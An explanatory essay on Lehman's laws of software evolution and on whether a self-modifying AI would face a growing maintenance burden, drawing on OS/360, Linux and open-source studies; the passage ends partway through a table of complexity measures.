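# Lehman's laws of software evolution and whether a self-modifying AI would face a rising maintenance burden

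## What are Lehman's laws, and how could they apply to an AI?

Lehman's laws of software evolution are eight generalisations about what happens to a program after people start using it. The computer scientist Meir Lehman formulated them between 1974 and 1996, drawing at first on his work with Laszlo Belady at IBM. Their central idea is that software in real use has to keep changing, and each round of changes makes the next one harder unless somebody puts effort into upkeep.

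Lehman was thinking of human programmers. Some AI systems now rewrite parts of the software they run on, and a much-discussed possibility is that they might speed up AI progress by repeatedly improving themselves. If a self-modifying AI had to spend a growing share of its effort on maintaining itself, that process would slow down. People disagree about whether it would have to, and the answer depends partly on what Lehman claimed.

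### From three laws to eight

IBM hired Lehman in 1964 to help build computers, and in 1968 asked him to look into its programming practices, according to *On the evolution of Lehman's Laws* (Godfrey and German, 2013). He found that programmers were counting their daily lines of code and passed tests, and by those counts productivity was rising. Lehman thought that productivity over the whole life of the product had probably fallen. The product was OS/360, the operating system for IBM's mainframes, and the data he analysed eventually covered some 26 releases, according to *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, Ramil and colleagues, 1997). IBM kept his 1969 report confidential and did not change how it programmed.

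Lehman moved to Imperial College London in 1972, and his inaugural lecture there in 1974 contained three laws. Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013) report in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* that there were five laws by 1978, a hint of a sixth in a 1991 footnote, and eight laws in 1996. The dates below come from Lehman and Ramil (2001), *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*.

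| Law | Date | In plain words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I. Continuing change | 1974 | Users find a program less and less satisfactory unless its developers keep adapting it. |
| II. Increasing complexity | 1974 | A program grows more complex as developers change it, unless they work to hold the complexity steady or reduce it. |
| III. Self-regulation | 1974 | The process of change regulates itself, so that measures of it follow steady trends. |
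| IV. Conservation of organisational stability | 1978 | The average rate of work on a program stays about constant over its life, or over long stretches of it. |
| V. Conservation of familiarity | 1978 | Growth per release tends to level off or decline, because everyone involved has to keep up with the program. |
| VI. Continuing growth | 1991 | Developers have to keep adding functions to keep users satisfied. |
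| VII. Declining quality | 1996 | A program's quality appears to decline unless its developers rigorously adapt it to changes in its surroundings. |
| VIII. Feedback system | 1996 | The people and processes that change a program form a feedback system with many loops and levels. |

The dates are slightly uncertain (the 1997 paper dates laws IV, V and VI all to 1980), and the wording also changed. Law II was about "entropy" in 1974 and about "complexity" from 1978. Under the original Law I, change continues until a new or restructured system becomes the cheaper option. Later versions dropped that clause, but replacement is one way an AI might escape a rising maintenance burden.

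Laws II and VII matter most for the AI question, and both depend on the condition that follows the word "unless". Law II concerns what repeated change does to the inside of a program, while law VII concerns how well the program fits the world. A payroll program left untouched for a year is as complex as it was, but it is a worse payroll program if the tax rules have changed. Lehman's *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, the 1996 paper that first published law VII, attributes the decline to the program's built-in assumptions going stale and users coming to expect more. The law uses the phrase "appears to decline" because quality in this sense is relative to what people want.

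Software does not have to decay under either law. A team that does enough upkeep can keep complexity flat for decades without contradicting Lehman. This makes the laws hard to test, because a fall in a program's complexity is not a counterexample if somebody worked to reduce it.

### Which programs, and what kind of law

Lehman first applied the laws to "large" programs, by which he meant roughly those that at least two separately managed groups worked on. He was never happy with this. Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, instead sorted programs by how they relate to their surroundings. The examples that follow are from Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017), a summary of that paper.

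An S-type program has a specification that completely defines what counts as correct. For example, a program that finds the lowest common multiple of two integers is finished once it is correct. Someone may later make it faster, but its answers will stay the same.

A P-type program approximately solves a problem that can be stated exactly but can't be solved exactly in practice. In chess, for example, the rules are complete, and a program could in principle play perfectly by working out every possible continuation. There are far too many continuations for that, so the programmer approximates and judges the result by how well it plays.

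An E-type program carries out some human activity and becomes part of it. Once traders have stock-trading software, for example, they trade differently, which changes the market the software was written for, and they then make new demands of the software.

Lehman claimed the laws only for E-type programs because this kind of feedback drives them. An S-type program gets no such feedback. P-type programs do change, but Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues (2013) explain in *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project* that these changes come only occasionally, when somebody revises the understanding of the problem, whereas users of an E-type program continually ask for changes.

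"Law" is a strong word for patterns in a handful of systems, as Lehman himself recognised in *On Understanding Laws, Evolution, and Conservation in the Large-Program Life Cycle* (Lehman, 1980). He wrote that programs do not change spontaneously: "People do the work". He inferred that no law of program evolution could be as precise as a law of physics, and that one might reasonably expect no regularity at all. He was surprised to find regular trends anyway, in about eight programs. He defended the word on the grounds that the forces behind the trends, such as budgets and the habits of large organisations, lie outside a programmer's control, so the programmer has to take them as given, much as a shopkeeper takes supply and demand. By 1996 he also admitted that "a strong intuition" had played a part in the choice of word, and that even his best case had offered only about twenty data points.

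Lehman's later research project, FEAST (Feedback, Evolution and Software Technology), gave the laws mixed support. Lehman and Ramil judged six of the eight laws (including law II) to be broadly consistent with the project's industrial data, which neither supported nor contradicted law VII. But Herraiz and colleagues cite a 1999 paper from the same project in which law II was the only law that simulation could not confirm, because there was too little data. Laws II and VII, the two that bear most on AI, are therefore not the best supported in Lehman's own work.

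Laws III, IV and V depend heavily on people. Lehman's reasons for them include management controls, trade unions, the supply of skilled staff and the time a team needs to absorb a big release. Laws II and VII depend more on the code and on a changing world, so they have a better chance of applying to a non-human maintainer. But Lehman wrote in 1980 that advances in programming technology might one day make the laws irrelevant or obsolete.

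### Complexity and the cost of upkeep

Lehman used "complexity" for several things. In the 1974 lecture, Herraiz and colleagues find three: the structure of the code itself, the dependencies between its parts, and how hard the code is to understand with the documentation at hand. What connects them is the number of parts and dependencies that someone has to understand in order to change a program safely. Nobody has a direct gauge for that, so researchers use proxies. A common one is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code, which is roughly its number of decision points plus one. Here is a five-line function that prices a museum ticket:

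```
def ticket(age, member):
    price = 10
    if age < 12: price = 5
    if member: price = price - 1
    return price
```

Two lines contain a decision, so the cyclomatic complexity is 2 + 1 = 3. (There are four paths through the function, but the fourth only recombines steps from the other three.) This measure doesn't count how many other functions call this one, or how many of them rely on the price being a whole number. Those dependencies often cause problems when somebody changes the function, and a program can gain more of them while every function in it stays short and simple. A claim that complexity rose therefore means little unless we know how it was measured.

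Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, for example by moving the museum's discounts into one table that all its pricing functions share. Technical debt refers to design shortcuts that save effort now but make later changes harder. For example, copying the ticket function for a second museum takes a minute, but every later change to the discounts must then be made in both copies.

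Lehman used the term "anti-regressive work" for effort that controls complexity without adding new function, and refactoring is the standard example. He used "maintenance" much more broadly, to cover every change after the first version, including new features, as Adrian Colyer notes in a blog summary of the 1980 paper *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*. Maintenance burden is a narrower notion, the share of available effort that goes into keeping a system working and changeable rather than making it more capable.

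Lehman argued in 1996 that the maintenance burden slows a software system's growth as it ages, whether or not its team tries to control complexity. Growing complexity makes each new function harder to add, but controlling it leaves less effort for new functions because resources are always limited.

That conclusion holds only if the limit is fairly tight. Suppose a team of ten has three people on upkeep, a burden of 30%, and seven on new functions. If the burden rises to 50% and the team stays at ten, only five people work on new functions. If the team has meanwhile doubled to twenty, ten people work on them, so new functions arrive faster despite the heavier burden. IBM could not keep doubling its number of programmers, but an AI that gets more capable, or can run more copies of itself, might sustain equivalent growth for quite a while.

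### What a self-modifying AI would be changing

"An AI that rewrites itself" can mean at least three different things, and Lehman's laws fit them unequally well.

The easiest target is the harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and a control loop. *A Self-Evolving Agent Runs Like a Gas* (2026) describes an agent with such a harness that can change only its library of plugins, which are small add-on programs. The paper looks ahead to a library of millions of versioned plugins that would resemble an operating system, the kind of software Lehman started with in OS/360. *Self-Evolving Software Agents* (2026) draws more openly on the software-evolution field. It proposes a framework in which agents use automated software evolution to revise their own goals, reasoning and actions.

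An AI could also change its training software, which prepares data, runs the training and scores the result. This is conventional code too, but it produces a new model, so a mistake in it may show up only later, in how that model behaves.

A self-modifying AI could also change its weights, the learned numbers in a neural network that determine its behaviour. In the usual method, which *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls "model evolution", the agent generates training data, and an optimisation procedure uses the data to adjust the weights in many small steps. Nobody edits them line by line. The paper counts a change as self-evolution only if it lasts beyond the current session, which excludes an agent that merely takes note of something earlier in a conversation.

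With these distinctions in place, the argument from Lehman's laws to a brake on self-improvement looks like this:

1. An AI that improves itself repeatedly does so by changing its harness, its training software or its weights.
2. Whatever it changes is an E-type program, or part of one.
3. As an E-type program changes, its complexity rises and its quality appears to decline, unless somebody does enough upkeep.
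4. Upkeep draws on the same limited supply of effort (for an AI, largely computing time) as new capability does.
5. The upkeep required grows faster than the AI's capacity to do it.

Conclusion: a rising share of the AI's effort goes into upkeep, and self-improvement runs increasingly below the pace it would have without that burden.

The first four premises, if true, establish only that maintenance takes some effort. The fifth is needed to show that it becomes a growing burden, and it is not one of Lehman's laws. Lehman came close to it by assuming limited resources and, in law IV, a roughly constant rate of work.

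People who design such agents have already raised something like the third premise. *Loosely-Structured Software* (2026) argues that self-modifying systems are hard to manage because a patch can help with the current task while making the system as a whole worse. This is a design concern, not a measured result, but it is very close to Lehman's worry about managers who chased visible short-term gains.

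### Is such an AI an E-type program?

Lehman's laws don't always apply to a self-modifying AI. A program that improves its chess by playing against itself is P-type, because the rules of chess never change, and Lehman made no claims about P-type programs. Much the same is true of an AI that tunes its own code against a fixed set of test problems and is never used outside the laboratory.

For an agent in real use, the harness seems a clear case of E-type software. Its users want new things, the tools it connects to change, and people change how they work because they have it. But Lehman's scheme does not cover software whose edits can change the skill of the programmer maintaining it. A botched release of OS/360 did not make IBM's programmers any less skilled. An agent that makes a bad edit to its own harness may be a worse programmer when it tries to repair the damage, and after a good edit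 it may be a better one. It isn't obvious whether this would raise or lower the maintenance burden on balance.

Training software is more mixed, since some of its pieces look purely S-type, such as a routine that multiplies two matrices. Lehman and Ramil considered a similar case, that of compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions. They classed compilers as S-type because compilers generally have formal specifications, but added that a compiler has to change whenever its language does, and that S-type pieces take on E-type characteristics inside a working system. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues also had to decide how to classify glibc, a standard library for the C programming language. Its developers wrote it mostly to satisfy published specifications, which suggests P-type, but the specifications and the supported hardware changed so much over the years that the researchers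 classed it as E-type. By the same reasoning, training software is E-type, because the hardware, the data and the aims of training keep changing.

Lehman's laws are hardest to apply to an AI's weights. People judge a model, like an E-type program, by what it does in the world. Law VII applies fairly easily, because a model with frozen weights falls behind as the world changes, just as the payroll program does. Law II is harder to apply because it concerns accumulated changes to a structure that somebody has to understand before altering it safely, whereas a training procedure adjusts billions of numbers without anyone understanding them first.

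## Why would repeated change make a program harder to change?

Lehman's second law describes a pattern but doesn't explain it. The explanation matters for an AI because some causes would affect any maintainer, while others come from people forgetting things, changing jobs or answering to a manager.

Code does not wear out, but the computer scientist David Parnas, in *Software Aging* (1994), described two ways in which a program can grow old. The first is "lack of movement", in which the owners leave the program alone while its users come to expect more. Parnas's first product, from 1960, would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but nobody would use it. The second is "ignorant surgery", in which people who don't understand the program's design change it and damage its structure.

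The first cause corresponds roughly to law VII and the second to law II. The only way to fix the first is to change the program, which creates an opportunity for the second.

### Interactions between parts

Suppose the museum from the earlier example also has a gift-voucher function, which relies on ticket prices being whole numbers. When somebody adds a 15% student discount, the ticket function works correctly but the voucher function breaks. In *On Understanding Laws, Evolution, and Conservation in the Large-Program Life Cycle*, Lehman blamed hidden connections like this for the side effects of changes that look local. Those side effects need corrections, which can have side effects too.

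The number of possible connections between a program's parts grows faster than the number of parts. With n parts, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might interact, so doubling the parts from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the pairs, from 4,950 to 19,900.

But these are only possible interactions. If each part interacts with just five others, doubling the parts from 100 to 200 only doubles the connections, from 250 to 500. Good design aims for something like this. Parnas recommended "information hiding", which means confining whatever is likely to change, such as the type of terminal, to a small amount of code whose details the rest of the program doesn't depend on. He thought most programmers accepted the principle but few applied it. He also thought that even applying it rigorously would only slow the aging, because designers have to guess which changes will come. When they guess wrong, the new requirement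 means changing many parts.

Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, tried to track complexity in OS/360 by measuring the fraction of its modules (the units from which IBM assembled the system) that programmers had to handle for each release. Their fitted curve rises from about 14% to 62% by the twentieth release. Modules becoming more entangled would produce that curve, but so would managers asking for bigger changes, and they acknowledged that their measure does not separate the two causes.

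### Fixes that ignore the design

According to Parnas, the designer of a program usually starts from a simple concept, and a programmer who understands the concept can work out where a change belongs. A programmer who doesn't understand it puts the change somewhere else, and everyone who works on the program afterwards has to know both the original rules and the exception. After enough exceptions, the original designers no longer understand the program, and the people who made the changes never understood it.

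*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a compiler that worked very well, written by one group of programmers, A. A second group, B, wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger programming language. B's programmers were highly motivated and had the annotated code, full documentation and a contract for advice from A. They sent their proposed designs to A for review.

In several major cases, A found that B had overlooked facilities already in the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. B had instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's "power and simplicity". A's members spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure.

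B's patches might well have worked. Naur argues that programmers can usually make a given modification in many ways that all produce the behaviour they wanted, but only some of these fit the program's design. Tests that check only behaviour can't detect the difference, so a program can pass every test while getting steadily harder to change.

Patches accumulate for two further reasons. Parnas notes that adding new code is the easiest way to add a feature, because modifying old code requires understanding it first. Obsolete code also stays in a program until somebody deliberately removes it. Lehman contrasted software with physical systems, whose parts wear out and need replacing.

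### Fixes that introduce new defects

Some fixes are wrong. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of OS/360, estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that fixing a defect has a 20 to 50 percent chance of introducing another.

Call that chance p, and assume it is the same for every fix. Removing an original defect takes one fix. With probability p, that fix introduces a new defect and the team needs a second fix. The second fix may fail in the same way, so the team needs a third with probability p², and so on. The expected number of fixes per original defect is

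1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

This comes to 1.25 fixes at p = 0.2 and 2 fixes at p = 0.5, where half of the fixes repair damage from earlier ones.

Fixes that introduce new defects add work, but the number of fixes per defect grows over time only if p, the average number of new defects per fix, rises. If p stays at 0.5, removing a defect takes an average of two fixes in the program's first year and two in its twentieth. At p = 0.8 it takes five, and at p = 0.9 it takes ten. If p reaches 1 or more, the expected number of fixes is infinite. Parnas reports that observers had documented such cases even in the industry's early years. Every attempt to make those systems fail less often made them fail more often, and often the owners could only abandon the product or stop repairing it.

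Brooks expected programs to move in this direction, and Salon's *A unified theory of software evolution* (2002) quotes his prediction that "sooner or later the fixing ceases to gain any ground". His figure of 20 to 50 percent doesn't imply this by itself. p would also have to rise over time, and the obvious possible causes are the growing number of interactions and the shrinking number of people who understand them.

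Haste may also make a program harder to change. In the OS/360 data, programmers had to handle a larger fraction of the system in releases on which they worked faster. Belady and Lehman inferred that maintenance teams tended to remove the symptoms of a fault without finding its cause. They could not establish this from their statistics, but they reported that several people who had watched or taken part in the work independently agreed.

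Belady and Lehman also built a model in which a program becomes harder to maintain even though its number of faults stays constant. At each release, some faults survive and the work creates new ones, so faults have different histories. One might date from the original design, while another might have been introduced during the repair of a fault that an earlier repair had created. The number of possible histories doubles with each release and reaches 64 by the seventh. They used this number as a measure of complexity because they reasoned that a team can't maintain a system well without knowing where its faults came from.

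The reasoning is plausible, but the doubling can't continue for long. By the eleventh release there are 1,024 possible histories, but a program with 100 faults can have at most 100 different histories.

### Knowledge that leaves with the programmers

Naur had a more radical explanation for the decay of programs. He argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds, and that the code is secondary. A programmer who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, justify why it is the way it is, and see how best to fit in a new demand. This last ability depends on noticing that the new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than they can write down what makes two faces alike, so documentation can never contain the whole theory.

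On this view, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it still produces useful results. This becomes visible when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur held that reviving a program from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He advised new teams to throw the old code away and solve the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more than reviving the program.

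He gave two cases as evidence. In the first, other programmers took over group B's compiler without advice from group A. About ten years later the original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made it useless. The second case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers elsewhere, who had the documentation and full guidance, regularly got stuck on problems that the longtime programmers solved easily.

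These two cases show that good documentation can fall short, but they can't support a claim nearly as strong as "strictly impossible." Lehman's law requires only the weaker claim that programmers usually know important things about a program that nobody has written down. Treude (2026), in *Disposable Implementations*, imagines a payment service whose code retries failed transactions in a particular way because of a past accident. Nobody documented the safeguard or wrote a test for it, so AI agents leave it out when they write a replacement from the surviving documents and tests.

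Belady and Lehman's best-known equation is about this gap between a program's complexity and people's understanding of it. The usual form is

M = p + K·e^(c − d)

M is the total maintenance effort. Here p is productive effort, such as analysis, design, coding and testing, rather than Brooks's probability. K is a constant that must be estimated from data on real projects, c is the complexity caused by poor structure and documentation, and d is how familiar the maintainers are with the program.

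With p = 10 and K = 1, maintenance takes 11 units of effort when familiarity matches complexity (c = d), 12.7 when complexity exceeds familiarity by one, and 30.1 when the gap is three. So a complex program need not take much effort to maintain if its maintainers know it well, and the effort can rise sharply when a team loses experienced members, even if nobody has changed the code.

The origin of this well-known equation is not entirely clear. GeeksforGeeks' *Belady's and Lehmann's Model in Software Engineering* credits it to work from 1972. Belady and Lehman's 1976 paper does not contain it, but has a similar equation in which complexity is proportional to 2^(G − DAL), where G grows as the program ages and DAL stands for "documentation, accessibility, and learning". They described this relation as qualitative. Neither version supports precise forecasts, and in the familiar one, maintenance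 effort rises over time only if c grows faster than d.

### Upkeep that can wait

A team that knows its program is deteriorating can do anti-regressive work. Lehman observed that organisations rarely list this work among a project's objectives, because it only keeps the program from getting worse and has no immediate or visible benefit. They do list performance targets and completion dates, so the program's structure deteriorates a little with each change.

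Belady and Lehman put this into a budget:

B = P + A + C

B is the effort available in each period. P is progressive work, which makes the program do more, and A is anti-regressive work. C is the extra effort needed to cope with complexity built up through earlier neglect. Each unit of progress requires an amount k of anti-regressive work to keep complexity from growing. Managers choose how much of that amount to fund. They cannot control C directly and can reduce it only by concentrating on restructuring.

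Suppose a team has 100 units of effort per quarter and k is 0.25, so each unit of progress requires 0.25 units of upkeep. If the team does all the required upkeep, it spends 80 units on progress and 20 on upkeep every quarter. A second team does no upkeep and makes 100 units of progress in the first quarter, skipping 25 units of upkeep. If each skipped unit adds 0.1 units of extra work to every later quarter (an invented figure), the second team's progress falls to 97.5 units in the second quarter and about 95.1 in the third.

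The second team's progress stays at 80 or above until the tenth quarter, and its total output stays ahead of the careful team's until the twentieth, five years after the start. By then it spends 38% of its effort on the consequences of neglect, and that share is still rising. A manager who expects to change jobs or replace the program within four years does better by skipping the upkeep.

Real managers usually intervene at some point. Belady and Lehman simulated managers who neglect upkeep until progress falls alarmingly, then order a clean-up, and relax again once things improve. The simulated program grew in waves, as OS/360 had, and C kept rising in the long run.

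OS/360 grew by more than about 400 modules in only three releases. IBM had to follow the first with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two ran late and performed disappointingly, and after the last one the system split into at least two systems.

### Growth with a fixed amount of effort

How much these mechanisms slow a program's growth depends on how costs rise with size. Belady and Lehman compared two cases, both with a constant workforce. If errors come only from the work that people do, repairs take a fixed share of their time and the program can grow at a steady rate forever. If a larger program also generates more errors because of its size, growth stops at a maximum of

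h(1 − FR)/(RD)

where h is the hours of work available per month, F is the number of errors that people introduce per hour of work, R is the hours needed to repair an error, and D is the number of extra errors per module per month. With h = 1,000, F = 0.05, R = 4 and D = 0.1, repairing the errors that come from the work itself takes 200 hours. That leaves 800. Each module needs 0.4 hours of repairs a month, so at 2,000 modules the whole 800 hours go on upkeep and nothing is left for growth. Doubling the workforce doubles the maximum. If the owner later cuts the workforce back, the program may be too big for the people who remain, and errors pile up.

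The Polish computer scientist Władysław Turski proposed a model in 1996 in which growth slows down but never stops:

S(n+1) = S(n) + E/S(n)²

S(n) is the program's size at release n, and E is the effort put into each release, which the model assumes is constant. Dividing by the square of the size reflects the idea that adding something gets harder as the number of pairs of parts that might interact grows.

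If a program starts with 100 modules and E = 100,000, the first release adds 100,000/100² = 10 modules. The second release starts from 110 modules and adds 100,000/110², or 8.26, and the third adds 7.15.

Growth over many releases is easier to calculate if it is treated as continuous. Then dS/dn = E/S², which gives S³ = S₀³ + 3En, where S₀ is the starting size. Each doubling takes eight times as many releases as the one before. Growing from 100 modules to 200 takes (200³ − 100³)/300,000, or about 23 releases, and growing from 200 to 400 takes about 187.

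Much of this depends on the assumption that interactions grow with the square of the program's size. If each part interacted with only five others, the effort of adding a module need not rise. It also depends on E staying constant. OS/360 gives that assumption some support, since its programmers handled about eleven modules a day over most of its life, despite major changes in methods, tools and staffing. But not every system has followed Turski's curve (Linux has grown faster), and the curve would look quite different if E grew along with the program.

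### Which causes depend on human maintainers?

Some difficulties of maintenance come from the program and its surroundings, so even a maintainer that never forgot anything, never left and had no manager would face them. Parts of the program would still interact. If thirty functions relied on ticket prices being whole numbers, the maintainer would have to check all thirty before changing that. It would also have to guess what users will want in five years, and some of its fixes would probably be wrong.

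A little evidence suggests that poorly structured code takes more work for AI agents to change too. Treude cites an informal experiment by the programmer Edwards-Alexander on a 17,000-line file that AI agents had written. Making the same change required 83% less input text for the model after the file was refactored. This was one file, so the size of the saving may not be typical.

Loss of knowledge looks like a much more human problem. For the imaginary maintainer, d in Belady and Lehman's equation would stay high for as long as it worked on the program. Whether a real AI agent resembles this maintainer depends on what the agent remembers between sessions. An agent that starts each session with no record of the last one is more like a team that replaces its whole staff every morning, and Naur's problem is worse for it than for group B. Treude also cites a writer named Piccoli, who is concerned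 that if an agent makes detailed design decisions without communicating them, neither the agent nor the developer ends up with the understanding that Naur thought essential.

Programmers patch code and postpone upkeep partly for human reasons. Salon reports that Chris Landauer, a computer scientist at the Aerospace Corporation, found Lehman's data impressive but wondered whether the explanation was "sociological", with programmers preferring to write new code rather than repair or replace the old. An AI might have picked up the same preference from human code, but complexity doesn't make that preference necessary. The difficulty of motivating people to do unrewarding work might also disappear. Upkeep would still take effort well before it brought any benefit, and a developer who rewards an AI only for completing today's task gives it the same incentive to postpone upkeep as the manager who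 plans to leave within four years.

The assumption of constant effort has the least to do with complexity. It reflects how slowly large organisations change their budgets and staff, and it need not hold for an AI.

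## Does software grow more complex as it evolves?

Interacting parts, careless fixes and lost knowledge are reasons to expect a program to become harder to change. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested this expectation against the records of real programs, at first commercial and later mostly open-source. They have found that programs in use nearly always grow, and that their total complexity, by the usual measures, grows too. They have found much less evidence that a typical change gets harder to make, which a rising maintenance burden would require.

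### The OS/360 data

Herraiz and colleagues point out that the first version of the laws was based on a single program, OS/360. Belady and Lehman excluded its first release, because building a system is different from maintaining it, and another release that was outside the main line of development. Their analysis used 21 sets of observations.

For each release they had four numbers: its place in the sequence, the days since the previous release, the number of modules in the system and the number of modules that programmers had handled. None of these measures complexity, so they defined it as the fraction of modules handled, a definition they called "clearly inadequate" but used because they had the data for it.

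The formula they fitted to the rising fraction was

C = 0.14 + 0.0012R²

where C is the fraction handled and R is the release number. It gives 101% at the twenty-seventh release, which is impossible. Belady and Lehman knew that the formula would fail as the fraction approached 100%, and they reported that an exponential curve also fitted. Their data show that the fraction rose, but they are a poor guide to how it would have continued.

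Programmers kept handling about eleven modules a day while the time between releases grew, which might also explain why the fraction rose. Suppose the system has 3,000 modules and a release takes 60 days. Programmers handle 660 modules, or 22%. Later the system has 4,500 modules and a release takes 200 days, so they handle 2,200 modules, or 49%. The fraction has more than doubled, although programmers work at the same pace and the modules may be no more entangled than before. Complexity could still have made releases take longer, but the fraction alone isn't enough to confirm that.

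The longer intervals between releases also affect the growth figures. OS/360 grew steadily by about 200 modules per release, but its growth slowed when measured by calendar time. Many later researchers plotted growth against dates, which makes their results hard to compare with Lehman's.

Lawrence made an early statistical criticism of the laws in 1982. Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011), in *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, report that Lawrence followed nine projects over periods of three to nine years, tested the five laws that existed at the time, and found little support for any except the first. The number of modules a project gained between releases looked statistically random. Lawrence partly blamed the laws themselves, because Lehman had not defined "complexity" or "change" precisely enough to test. Each researcher had to choose a measure, and the result could depend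 on that choice.

### Slower growth as evidence of complexity

Lehman returned to the question in the 1990s with FEAST. The project's first data came from the British company Logica and covered FW, an eight-year-old financial transaction system that ran at about a hundred sites. Lehman and colleagues received data on some 100 releases from the most recent five years. Many only fixed faults for the customers affected and left the program the same size, so the researchers analyzed only 21 releases. Leaving out those fixes makes sense in a study of growth, but they were part of the maintenance burden.

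FW grew from 977 modules to 2,699. The researchers fitted two models to this growth, a straight line and Turski's inverse-square curve. They judged law II to be supported because Turski's curve fitted and predicted the growth well. They inferred the complexity of FW's code from its slowing growth and did not measure it.

The inference is weak, partly because the straight line fitted about equally well. Lehman and colleagues preferred the curve for several reasons, including that it captured the growth in complexity described by law II, so using the curve to support law II was partly circular.

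Their better argument for Turski's curve was that it needed less data than a straight line. When they estimated the curve's one parameter from only the first six releases, the average error over all 21 was about 75 modules, and adding later releases barely changed that. The straight line needed more data before its error settled at about 86 modules.

The published sizes allow a rough check of how strong this evidence is. FW had 1,902 modules at its eleventh release. If we fit both models to the first and eleventh releases and project them forward, we get:

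| Release | Straight line | Turski's curve | Actual size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | 2,642 | about 2,270 | 2,315 |
| 21 | 2,827 | about 2,340 | 2,699 |

At release 19, the curve fits much better than the line. Release 20 then added 381 modules, and from that point on the line fits better. Lehman and colleagues noted that the last two points looked like outliers but did not try to explain them. Because one large release can reverse this finding, it is not strong support for a law.

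Even a clear slowdown could have several causes. Customers might have wanted fewer new functions, or Logica might have moved programmers to another product. The FW data included the size of each release and the number of modules changed, but not the effort spent on each release.

### Linux and other open-source programs

Most tests of the laws came after 1996, when Lehman published his last revision. Herraiz and colleagues, who reviewed the literature through 2011, found that most reported failures of the laws involved open-source software.

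The best-known case is the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu studied 96 releases from 1994 to 2000, during which the kernel grew from about 200,000 lines of code to more than two million. Its size rose roughly with the square of time, whereas under Turski's model growth should have slowed. Lehman objected that the studies were not comparable, because Godfrey and Tu had counted lines and he had counted modules.

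Israeli and Feitelson, in *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, extended the work to 810 versions, released between March 1994 and August 2008. They found that growth kept accelerating up to version 2.5 and was closer to linear in version 2.6, which began in December 2003. They judged the trends by eye and drew conclusions mainly from strong effects, because a statistical test would have needed exact definitions of the laws, which other researchers could dispute. They concluded that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, was wrong to predict in 1999 that its growth would slow as the kernel's functions stabilised.

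Israeli and Feitelson saw no evidence that complexity was constraining the growth of Linux. Their reading is reasonable, but thousands of developers have contributed to Linux, and a growing team can add functions faster even while its maintenance burden rises. A program's growth can also slow because its team is shrinking, even if the maintenance burden is steady.

About half of Linux's source files are in two directories that adapt it to particular processors and devices. Godfrey and German note that device drivers alone came to make up more than 60% of the source code. Drivers are mostly independent of each other and communicate with the rest of the kernel through a fairly narrow interface. Someone writing a printer driver doesn't need to understand the drivers for sound cards. The kernel can therefore gain thousands of lines of driver code without its existing code becoming harder to change.

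This is good evidence against Turski's assumption that the difficulty of adding a part grows with the square of a program's size. It is weaker evidence against law II, which doesn't specify quadratic growth.

Other open-source programs differ in whether their growth speeds up or slows down. Neamtiu and colleagues studied nine C programs, covering 705 releases and a combined 108 years of development. They fitted each program's size in lines to a power of time, where a power of 1 means steady growth, a higher power means growth that speeds up, and a lower one means growth that slows down. Samba, which lets Windows and Unix computers share files, had a power of 2.3 and grew from 5,514 lines to more than a million. Bison, a tool for programmers, had a power of 1.6. The other seven were below 1, and three of them were between 0.34 and 0.37, close to the cube root that Turski's model predicts,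 although Turski measured time in releases rather than days.

Neamtiu and colleagues also tested Turski's cube-root curve directly, using modules and release numbers as Lehman had. All nine programs passed, but the test was very easy to pass because any steadily rising series resembles a cube-root curve to some extent. Over a long series of releases, a program that grew in a straight line would have an R² of about 0.92 against the cube root of the release number, where 1 is a perfect fit. Samba passed with an R² of 0.82 even though its growth was accelerating. So a good fit to the curve doesn't show that growth slowed down, let alone that complexity slowed it.

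### Total and average complexity

Researchers with access to the code can measure complexity directly. Israeli and Feitelson calculated the cyclomatic complexity of each version of the whole Linux kernel. The total rose as the code grew, but the average per function fell. The median function had a cyclomatic complexity of 4 in 1994, 3 from 1995 and 2 from 2003. They attributed the falling average mainly to the addition of many small functions.

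Suppose, for example, that the museum's program has ten functions, each with a cyclomatic complexity of 6, for a total of 60 and an average of 6. Programmers then add twenty small functions with a complexity of 2 each. The total rises to 100, the average falls to 3.3, and the median falls from 6 to 2. The original ten functions are no simpler, because nobody has changed them.

A rise in total cyclomatic complexity isn't enough to confirm law II. Every function has a cyclomatic complexity of at least 1, so the total rises whenever somebody adds a function. If law II meant only that the total rises, it would follow from law VI, which says that programs keep growing. A fall in the average per function doesn't refute law II either, since new code can lower the average without making the old code easier to change.

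Law II holds only if someone has to understand more to make a typical change as the software evolves. In the museum example, this depends on how the twenty new functions relate to the old ones. If all twenty rely on ticket prices being whole numbers, anyone who wants to change that has twenty more functions to check. If none of them do, the change is as easy as before. The average complexity nearly halves and the total rises by two-thirds in both cases, so neither number shows whether the change has become harder. Belady and Lehman's fraction of modules handled was flawed but closer to the right idea, because it measured how much people had to handle.

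Neamtiu and colleagues tried five measures of complexity. Two of them concern common coupling, which occurs when modules depend on the same global variables. For each program, they fitted a straight line to each measure over time and counted the measure as rising if the slope was positive and statistically significant.

| Measure | Programs in which it rose |
| --- | --- |
| Total cyclomatic complexity | 9 of 9 |
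| Total common coupling | 9 of 9 |
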